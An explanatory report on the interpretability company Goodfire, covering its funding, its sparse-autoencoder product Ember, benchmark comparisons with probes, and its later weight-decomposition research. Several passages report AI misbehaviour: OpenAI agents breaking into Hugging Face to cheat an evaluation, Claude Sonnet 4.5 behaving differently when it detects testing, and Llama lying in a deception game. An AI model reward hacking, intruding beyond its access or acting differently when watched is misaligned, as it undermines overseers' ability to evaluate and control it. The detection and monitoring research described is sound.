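# Goodfire's commercial bet on sparse autoencoders and its later change of research direction

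## What is Goodfire, and how has its business changed?

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. It makes tools for examining AI models and changing how they behave. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded the company in 2024, and by the end of that year it had launched Ember, a product built on a technique called the sparse autoencoder. Goodfire retired Ember's sparse-autoencoder interface in February 2026, the same month investors valued the company at $1.25 billion. It now sells a broader research platform, Silico. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire researchers study the internals of its models.

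### Background

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes while processing an input are called activations. They change with every prompt, while the model's parameters, or weights, stay fixed after training and determine what the model computes. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its own results to it. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden units, called neurons, each output a single activation.

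The simplest way to interpret a model, noting what each neuron responds to, often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they seem to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron might be active on both cooking verbs and the names of rivers. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

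A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for separating the overlapping concepts in a model's activations. It is a second, smaller network that engineers train to rewrite those activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. Each item, called a feature, ideally matches one concept that a person can name. Engineers don't choose the concepts in advance, and another language model usually labels the features afterwards.

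Engineers can also use features to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. With an SAE, an engineer can do this by raising or lowering a single feature. In a demonstration for *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire steered one of Meta's open models towards pirate speech, and the model used it to describe the Andromeda galaxy.

In 2024, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked like the basis for a product. Developers could change how a model behaved by rewording its prompt or training it on new data, but they had little idea what either change did inside the model. With a searchable list of labelled features, they might be able to find the features causing a fault and adjust them directly, without retraining. The method could also be applied to different models, since an SAE needs only a record of a model's activations to learn from.

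### The founders and the seed round

According to Contrary Research, an arm of the venture capital firm Contrary, Ho founded the recruitment software company RippleMatch in 2016 after a frustrating job search in his last year at Yale, and Balsam was its founding engineer. Both left in 2023, convinced that reducing the risks of AI was the most important problem they could work on. That December, Ho argued on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long worried about these risks, that for-profit companies could grow much faster than non-profits. He added that startups working on short-term safety problems would be well placed to work on long-term ones.

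McGrath had co-founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He left in March 2024 to start a company that would make interpretability useful. A document he had written about his plans matched much of what Ho and Balsam believed, and the three founded Goodfire that June. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of American for-profit company that commits to a public purpose as well as shareholder returns. In a press release published by Venture Capital Access Online as *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026), Goodfire states its purpose as building safe and powerful AI "not by scaling alone, but by understanding the intelligence we're building".

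Lightspeed Venture Partners led Goodfire's $7 million seed round. Contrary Research dates the round to August 2024, while SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) puts it closer to October. Menlo Ventures also invested through a fund it runs jointly with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, so Anthropic had a connection with Goodfire from the first round.

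The founders hired people who had helped create the methods the company meant to sell. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, highlighted two of them in the firm's *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). Lee Sharkey had pioneered the use of SAEs on language models and co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Nick Cammarata had started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic.

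### Ember and the Series A

Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024. In the launch post, Goodfire called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network's computations. Through the API, a customer's software could read and steer two Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, running on Goodfire's machines. Goodfire named Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, and Apollo Research as early users.

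In January 2025, Goodfire gave away the SAEs that Ember ran on, announcing the release in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. It charged for hosting and for the tools for finding and adjusting features. In August 2025, Contrary Research listed prices of $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger (a token is a word or a piece of one), with a cap of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer who ran the larger model continuously at that cap for a month would have owed about $4,100. On those terms, Goodfire would have needed either many heavy users or separate contracts with large ones to earn much from Ember.

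Goodfire announced a $50 million Series A round led by Menlo Ventures on 17 April 2025. Anthropic also took part, and Menlo described this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Other investors included Lightspeed, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing and South Park Commons. Goodfire did not publish a valuation, but Contrary Research puts it at $200 million.

In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, the company promised that Ember would decode a model's neurons and give "direct, programmable access to its internal thoughts". Users would discover knowledge hidden in their models, shape the models' behaviour precisely and make them perform better, and the platform would work on any kind of model. SiliconANGLE's report of the round gives a more concrete idea of the promise:

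- A developer whose model gave a wrong answer could find the components responsible and disable them.
- The same approach would protect a model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads.
- A company building a customer-support chatbot could strip out the parts of a model that it did not need, and so run a more efficient one.
- Someone who wanted puns in every reply could simply ask for them, and Ember would find and change the right components.

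One phrase in the announcement was imprecise, because Ember worked with SAE features rather than decoding neurons one by one. Its makers had adopted these features because single neurons were hard to interpret. Goodfire had been more cautious when writing for researchers. In its 2024 post on Llama, it acknowledged that its SAEs captured only a fraction of the model's computation and that nobody yet knew whether this shortfall was fundamental. Sonya Huang, introducing Ho on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, went further than Goodfire's researchers had and credited his team with successfully disentangling superposition.

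Das argued for investing in Goodfire because AI models would soon be everywhere, and people would not accept decisions about their lives from systems nobody understood, just as they would not want to fly with an autopilot whose behaviour was unknown. He said Goodfire had the best team to make the models understandable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. As evidence that Goodfire's tools already worked, Das and the company both cited the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation. Its co-founder Patrick Hsu said the tools had extracted new biological concepts from Evo 2, the institute's DNA model. Neither Das nor Goodfire disclosed revenue or the number of paying customers.

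Contrary Research was enthusiastic too, but it set out some risks. The leading AI companies, which had the most use for interpretability, could afford their own teams, and Anthropic, a Goodfire shareholder, was already investing heavily in one. Large technology companies also often hired away AI startups' staff. And researchers still disagreed about how well the methods worked. Contrary Research cited the view of Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, that interpretability alone might not reliably catch a deceptive model. It also mentioned probes as an alternative. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one thing, and it doesn't need an SAE.

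### The Series B and the end of the SAE interface

Goodfire announced its Series B on 5 February 2026 in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. It raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, about six times the valuation Contrary Research gives for the previous spring. B Capital, which had taken part in the Series A, led the round. Menlo, Lightspeed, Wing and South Park Commons invested again, and DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invested for the first time. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among the participants, though its list ends with "and others". According to the press release, the company has raised over $200 million in total.

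Goodfire was now promoting "intentional design". Ember, its flagship product ten months earlier, appears in neither the announcement nor the press release. The company argued that developers train a model by feeding it data and watching a few overall measures of progress, mostly without knowing what the model is learning or why. Interpretability, it said, could show them which internal parts correspond to an unwanted behaviour, so that they could target those parts in training. As its main example, Goodfire reported halving hallucinations, or invented facts, in a language model. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, guided by what interpretability tools found inside the model.

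This was a more ambitious use of the technology than Ember, which altered a model's activations during use without changing its weights. The new approach was applied during training, when the weights are set. By then, some of Goodfire's researchers were also studying weights by splitting them into simple parts.

The other half of the pitch was scientific discovery. A model that outperforms human experts on some task may have learned something they do not know, and Goodfire proposed to extract it. McGrath had helped show that this was possible before he founded the company. In an earlier paper, he and his co-authors extracted new chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster. Goodfire then applied the idea to medicine with Prima Mente, an early customer that had built a model to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA. According to SiliconANGLE's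 *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026), Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, whose diagnostic value the existing literature did not cover. Goodfire called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.

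Goodfire was also looking for a different kind of customer. Developers had been able to pay for Ember by the token. In early 2026, Goodfire's staff used its new platform, which it called a "model design environment", for their own research and then with clients in a shared workspace. The company said it chose these partners selectively and was seeking a few organisations that wanted custom models. Besides Prima Mente, it named the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners, but it did not say what any of them paid.

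In the same month, Goodfire retired the old interface. It added a one-line update to the top of its 2024 post on Llama, saying that its "SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated", which means that it has stopped supporting them or plans to withdraw them. Goodfire gave no reason. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in an independent directory of APIs, describes the company as consolidating its interpretability work into Silico but doesn't explain why.

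### Silico

Silico began as an internal tool. It is built around an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model and reports the results. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* also describes a workspace where a team can train and debug its models. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Balsam about the launch for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, describes the aim as making Goodfire's expertise available to people who cannot hire its researchers. The platform handles chores such as managing clusters of processors and makes some of the judgements about which experiments are worth running.

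Enterprise customers pay $1,000 a month for each user. Labenz compares this with the price of Goodfire's custom research projects, in which its engineers work directly with the client. That price can easily reach seven figures. Goodfire planned discounts and grants for AI safety researchers. It had thus replaced Ember's metered access with custom projects for a few clients and subscriptions for teams that want to do the work themselves.

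According to the research firm Verdantix, individual researchers can download Silico for macOS, and companies can run it on their own infrastructure. Verdantix lists Silico's users as AI research teams in the life sciences, robotics and language modelling, and Goodfire markets separate versions to those groups. Ember offered two language models that Goodfire had already fitted with SAEs, whereas Silico's users bring their own models, which may process DNA or a robot's camera images instead of text.

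Goodfire still offers to decompose a customer's model into interpretable features, but it now uses other methods too. Labenz and Balsam discussed predictive data debugging, which estimates what concepts a round of training is likely to affect, so that developers can correct the data before they train. They also discussed Goodfire's research on the geometric shapes in which models arrange related concepts, and its use of those shapes to improve steering. For monitoring, the company has turned to probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers built probes that can detect it while the model runs.

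### The OpenAI talks and agreement

Reward hacking had by then become an urgent problem for OpenAI. In July 2026 hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. As OpenAI's staff tried to understand this and other security breaches that summer, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire. This account comes from The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November 2026. The price in the headline is at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February.

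The talks covered a possible partnership as well as an acquisition. The Information's companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reported that Altman took a particular interest in the work of Cammarata, who was by then pursuing the idea that researchers can read neurons directly. Goodfire turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable some other way, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's account of The Information's reporting in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). All of this comes from press reports about private conversations, and the sum OpenAI explored paying is weaker evidence of Goodfire's worth than a completed sale or funding round would be.

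The partnership is better documented, because OpenAI announced it on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcement named four organisations that would work inside OpenAI to assess its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they would see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and could talk to the staff responsible. Goodfire was to place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the models' internals.

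OpenAI presented all four groups as independent assessors, but Goodfire's assignment differs from the others. Goodfire will mainly work on monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment (making models behave as intended), and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, wrote that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The terms for two of the other groups support his view. Apollo Research will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers, and OpenAI may not demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns during the project, but its first job is to help OpenAI build better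 models, much as it does for its other clients.

Mowshowitz did not object to that work, and he was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. But he thought the agreements with the four groups, taken together, fell short of Altman's September pledge to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees.

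## What could Ember do, and how well did its SAEs work?

Ember let developers search for concepts inside a language model, turn them up or down, and use them to classify text. Goodfire demonstrated all of this and acknowledged several of the flaws. In outside researchers' comparisons, simpler methods usually did better than SAEs at both steering and detection. The strongest result in SAEs' favour comes from a system Goodfire built for Rakuten to find personal information in customers' messages.

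### Training the SAE

Goodfire released its first version of the system in September 2024 as a chat interface for Meta's Llama 3 8B. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the engineers trained the SAE on the model's activations as it processed LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They recorded the residual stream at layer 19 for every token and shuffled the recordings before training so that the SAE did not receive neighbouring tokens together.

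SAEs trained on ordinary web pages found interesting features, but these did not transfer as well to chat. Goodfire suspected that many features controlling a chatbot's behaviour, such as its style of reply, are active on special formatting tokens that occur only in chat data. Training on a broader mix of text produced more varied features, but they seemed less suitable for steering, and more of them were rarely or never active.

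An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$, here a list of 4,096 numbers, into a longer list $h$ of feature values. The decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation of $x$, written $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive activation. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction, the pattern of numbers that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

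Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|h\|_1$$

The squared term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation. The next term is the sum of the feature values times a constant $\beta$ that Goodfire tuned. This penalty pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. Raising $\beta$ makes the features sparser but the reconstruction less accurate.

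### Labelling and choosing features

Goodfire labeled each feature by showing Claude passages that activated it, both weakly and strongly, and asking what they had in common. It then tested whether a language model could use the label to pick out text that activated the feature, including when the alternatives came from features with similar labels.

Claude struggled to describe some of the most influential features. These are often active on punctuation or formatting tokens, where the model seems to store information about the conversation so far, and Claude tended to describe the token instead of that information.

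A feature with a good label may also have no effect on the answer. Goodfire therefore ranked features by how much a small increase in each would raise the model's score for the token it had chosen, relative to the average score of all tokens. Comparing with the average excluded features that simply raise every token's score. The software added up each feature's effect across the prompt and offered the user the highest-ranked features.

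### How steering works

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect. If Goodfire had put the reconstruction back into the model, the model would have lost everything the SAE had missed. To avoid this, Goodfire kept the error, $\epsilon$, and changed only the feature values, from $h$ to $\tilde{h}$:

$$x = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec} + \epsilon$$

$$\tilde{x} = W_{dec}\,\tilde{h} + b_{dec} + \epsilon$$

The model then carries on from $\tilde{x}$ through its remaining layers.

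Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $x = (2.1, 0.9)$, and the SAE has three features and no offset. The feature for astronomy has the direction (1, 0), politeness has (0, 1) and pirate speech has (0.6, 0.8). The encoder gives astronomy a value of 2, politeness 1 and pirate speech 0. The reconstruction is therefore (2, 1), and subtracting it from $x$ leaves an error of (0.1, −0.1). If an engineer sets pirate speech to 5, this adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the reconstruction and makes it (5, 5). Adding the error back gives an edited activation of (5.1, 4.9).

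The engineer would have got the same result by adding (3, 4) to the original activation. Steering with a single SAE feature amounts to adding a multiple of one direction, and the SAE supplies a labelled list of directions to choose from. Researchers have other ways to find a direction for a given concept that take less work, so they can test whether the SAE's directions are any better.

### Ember's functions and the released SAEs

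By the time it launched Ember in December 2024, Goodfire had automated much of this work. With Auto Steer, a developer described the desired behaviour in a short prompt, and Ember chose the features and their strengths. Developers could also set Ember to steer only when certain conditions were met. In one demonstration, when Ember detected signs of a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training, it turned up a feature for refusing. Goodfire tested this on a public set of jailbreak prompts and reported that the model became much more resistant, with no loss of performance or speed.

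Developers could also use features to classify text without changing the model. For financial sentiment analysis, Goodfire built a decision tree from three features of Llama 3.1 8B, labelled "partial ownship stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The tree, which classifies text by applying a short series of yes-or-no tests, was 75% accurate with little tuning. A person can easily follow such a classifier, but Goodfire gave no accuracy figure for a probe on the same data, so the result doesn't show whether the SAE helped.

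In January 2025, Goodfire released SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The 8B SAE reads layer 19 of 32 and has an average of 91 features active at a time. According to Goodfire's model card, the 70B SAE reads layer 50 of 80 and averages 121. The card does not give that SAE's total number of features, but *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 65,000 for each SAE. On those figures, fewer than one feature in 500 is active on a typical token. Goodfire had removed harmful features and dead ones, which never activate. Together these made up about 30% of the features in the 8B SAE and 3.5% in the 70B SAE.

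### The limits Goodfire reported

Goodfire's pirate-speech demonstration on Llama 3.3 70B showed that steering can damage a model's answers. Goodfire asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy while increasing the strength of the pirate feature in steps. A few pirate expressions appeared at a strength of 0.4, and the style changed completely at about 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, though the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong, and some distances were smaller and given in nautical units. At 1.4 every factual claim was false.

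Claude, which was grading the answers, still gave the last one a high score. Goodfire had asked it to judge whether the answer was coherent and sounded like a pirate, but not whether it was accurate. The same problem could affect Goodfire's other results, because the company relied heavily on language models to grade steering. For the January release, it had Claude score behaviours such as melancholy and anxiety for coherence and relevance to the task, and those criteria could also miss inaccurate answers.

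Some features were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire suggested that a model may spread a concept over several layers. An SAE at one layer would then capture only part of the concept, and later layers would add the rest back unchanged.

Goodfire also found duplicate features, which it called echo features. The training loss does little to prevent them, since two features at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. Turning up one duplicate was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour often meant turning down several at once. That made Ember less reliable for removing faults than for adding a style.

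Goodfire noted early evidence that making SAEs larger would not be enough to capture the computation they missed. Ember had one SAE per model for both steering and classification, but Goodfire found that steering worked best with smaller, sparser SAEs near the middle of a model, while classification probably needed larger ones nearer the beginning or end.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They had spent much of the previous year improving SAEs and wanted to know whether they could compete on a practical task. The task was detecting harmful requests to Google's Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training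 data.

An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on the unfamiliar examples. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, was 0.999. Classifiers using one SAE feature could not fit the training data. Those using about 20 features could, but they were distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. The team had expected SAEs to do well on these examples because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

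Two further tests helped explain the gap. The SAEs had learned mostly from non-chat text, so Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. On the unfamiliar examples, these probes scored lower than probes trained on the original activations, by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones, so some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent was in the part of the activations the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

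Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that this was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better, because the experiment tested whether it helps to rely on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the result was one of several disappointments, and that a gap this large suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks's point limits what the experiment can show about how faithfully SAEs describe a model, but it matters less for a product like Ember, whose customers could have used the probe instead. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of a separate study, also reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions.

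The main comparison for steering is *AxBench*, a benchmark by Stanford researchers (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It used 500 concepts for each layer tested in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of the SAEs' own features, so the SAEs did not have to find concepts they had never learned. A language model graded each steered answer on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three is poor. *AxBench* also measured concept detection by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

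| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is the simplest of these ways to find a direction. Researchers average the activations on text that contains a concept, average those on text that does not, and subtract one from the other. This method beat the SAEs at both detection and steering. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse, which fits Goodfire's observation that the two uses conflict.

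Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor automatic labels were partly to blame, and later work supports this. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled SAE features for Gemma 2 9B using the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only the best matches. These features steered about as well as LoRA on several topics, though still not as well as prompting. Many of the features were evidently better than their original labels had suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose features that matched a tag well, whereas an Ember customer would start with a behaviour and might not find a feature for it. They also call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful in research than in products.

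### Tests of Goodfire's own SAEs

The DeepMind and Stanford experiments used Gemma models and Google's SAEs. DeLeeuw and colleagues, a group of independent researchers, tested Goodfire's SAEs. They had Llama 3.3 70B play a game in which it held a secret role and could gain by lying about it. Using Goodfire's dashboard, they searched for features with labels related to deception and turned them down as far as possible, then up. The model kept lying despite changes to over 100 such features, although the same technique did stop it from mentioning bananas.

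Ember's SAE could therefore suppress a topic more easily than a kind of dishonesty. Duplicate features may explain some of the failures. They may also occur because a feature labelled "deception" responds to text about deceit but plays little part when the model itself lies.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave the 70B model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and compared all the SAE features at once. With both of Goodfire's SAEs, the cases where the model made the trade formed a separate cluster from those where it refused. This is weaker evidence than a working detector would provide, because the features that differed most in the 8B SAE concerned topics such as trading and securities regulation, and may reflect differences in the prompts' wording. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

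Steering can also lose its effect partway through an answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) analyses 146 cases in which a steered model went off topic and then corrected itself.

### DeepMind's change of strategy

Smith and colleagues decided to make SAE research a lower priority. They wrote that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but they still saw some use for them as one tool among others. In their own project, SAEs had helped them find a flaw in the data. While checking which SAE features best separated harmful requests from harmless ones, they noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking at punctuation. They corrected the data, which also helped the linear probes that later beat the SAEs.

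In late 2025 the team went further and gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with a concrete safety problem and trying the simplest methods first. Its leading example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in some tests because it often detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers steered it away from detecting this, about 8% of its behaviour in the tests was misaligned. The steering direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

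Google DeepMind still recommends SAEs for finding things that researchers did not know to look for, such as a hidden goal trained into a model, but other tools can also do this. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models with hidden behaviours and a choice of tools for finding them. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompted the models with questions.

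### Goodfire's response and the Rakuten system

Eric Ho argued for continuing in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* in July 2025. He wrote that researchers can measure and alter every part of a neural network, which biologists cannot do with a living thing, and that probably fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full time. SAEs had already shown that models contain many concepts people can recognise. He presented them as one of several methods, including a newer one, parameter decomposition, which works on a model's weights. These are reasons to expect progress in interpretability generally, but they are not evidence against the finding that simpler methods were better at the tasks Ember was sold for.

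Goodfire worked for Rakuten, which wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. The detector had to be trained on artificial messages, to protect customers' privacy, and then work on real ones. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* compares probes on raw activations with probes on SAE features. The SAE probes missed less personal information in the real messages, and Rakuten put them into use.

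For this, Goodfire trained a new SAE instead of using Ember's released one. The new SAE had 32,768 features at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and was trained on English and Japanese text. Goodfire suggested that its result differed from DeepMind's because the SAE was smaller relative to the model, the system had to classify each token separately, and real messages differed greatly from the artificial ones. Japanese may also have mattered, because the SAE probes had no advantage when Goodfire tested them on English alone.

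Goodfire had also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, for the same task. DeBERTa matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal information, and beat them when partial overlap was enough. The SAE probe was 10 to 500 times cheaper to run than asking a large model such as GPT-5 Mini or Claude Opus 4.1 to check the messages, but a probe on raw activations would have saved about as much money.

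Goodfire accepted that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice. It argued that a company can keep adding SAE probes to the same small model at almost no extra running cost, without affecting existing probes, and can inspect the features they rely on. Its staff also did not treat the Rakuten result as a general rule. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), a podcast interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, list personal information among the things that SAE features sometimes detect less well than raw activations do.

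## Why did Goodfire researchers turn to decomposing weights, and what have they shown?

Goodfire's researchers turned to weights because activations can show what a model represents without showing how the model computes it. They have since split a small language model's weights into about 10,000 parts, and used those parts to trace a few simple behaviours and edit one of the behaviours. That model has about a thousandth as many parameters as the larger model Ember offered, and repeating the method produces rather different parts each time.

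### The case for looking at weights

With an SAE, an engineer can see that a feature for pirate speech is active and turn it up, but the SAE doesn't show which weights detected that the user wanted pirate speech, or how later layers turn the feature into words. In the *Paper Summary* of its 2026 research, Goodfire objects that SAEs decode the inputs and outputs of a model's computations on some dataset, not the model itself. Goodfire had already seen how much the dataset matters with Llama, where SAEs trained on web pages and SAEs trained on chats learned different features from the same weights.

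Lee Sharkey, who manages this research at Goodfire, and his co-authors also object that SAEs and similar tools approximate part of a model with another network, usually a much wider one, which may compute the same outputs in a different way. They argue that this makes it hard for engineers to turn a finding about a feature into a precise change to the weights, or to predict what the model will do with unfamiliar text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument while crediting the older methods with significant advances. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* likewise says that researchers are still better at interpreting the information flowing through networks than the mechanisms that process it.

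These are good reasons to study a model's weights for someone who wants to edit the model or predict its behaviour in new conditions, but they matter less to a customer who only needs a probe.

Goodfire acquired its research on decomposing weights partly by hiring people who were already pursuing it. Sharkey criticized SAEs even though he had helped pioneer them. He had recently left Apollo Research for Goodfire when he discussed weight decomposition on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, in the episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun also moved from Apollo to Goodfire. Before leaving Apollo, they had done most of their work on the method Goodfire published in June 2025.

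### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq, Sharkey and two co-authors proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in early 2025. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Sharkey called it a sort of "model unmerging", as though a network were many specialised networks added together. APD looks for parts that add up to the original weights, are individually simple, and can reproduce the model's output on any given input with only a few switched on.

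APD needed too much memory for large models. Each part was a full set of weights, so splitting a model into 100 parts took about 100 times the model's memory. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many parts should be active on each input, and a poor choice gave the wrong decomposition even in tiny networks. APD used gradients to decide which parts mattered, but gradients estimate the effect of a small change and can be a poor guide to what happens when a part is removed.

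### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these large parts with much smaller ones. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent outputs one pattern, $u_c$, scaled by how much of another pattern, $v_c$, its input contains. For example, if $v_c$ is (1, 0) and $u_c$ is (3, 4), an input of (2, 5) contains 2 units of $v_c$, so the output is 2 × (3, 4) = (6, 8). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so SPD can separate computations that a network has stored in superposition.

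For every input, small trained networks give each subcomponent a causal importance, $g$, between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent for this input, and 0 means that removing it should make no difference. SPD tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \mathcal{U}(0,1)$$

$\mathcal{U}(0,1)$ means that $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 0.2 and $r$ is 0.5, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the subcomponent runs at 60% of its full strength. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always runs at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can run at any strength from zero to full.

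To test whether subcomponents are unimportant, it helps to remove each by a different random amount, because deleting them all together can hide pairs that cancel out. For example, if one subcomponent raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, deleting both leaves the output the same. Deleting only one changes the output, so the model is using both.

Random masks also guard against a decomposition that memorises the data. A method could create a separate part for every sentence and mark it as important only for that sentence. Those parts would reproduce all the outputs without explaining anything about the model. Random masks partly switch on the parts created for other sentences, which spoils the result.

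Training minimises four terms together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic-recon}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic-recon-layerwise}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance-minimality}}$$

The faithfulness term is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The two reconstruction terms compare the masked model's output with the original's, with masks applied to all layers at once or to one layer at a time. The last term adds up $|g|^p$ over all the subcomponents, where $p$ is a positive constant. Without this term, the method could satisfy the other terms by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1, which would simplify nothing. The constants $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ set how much each term counts.

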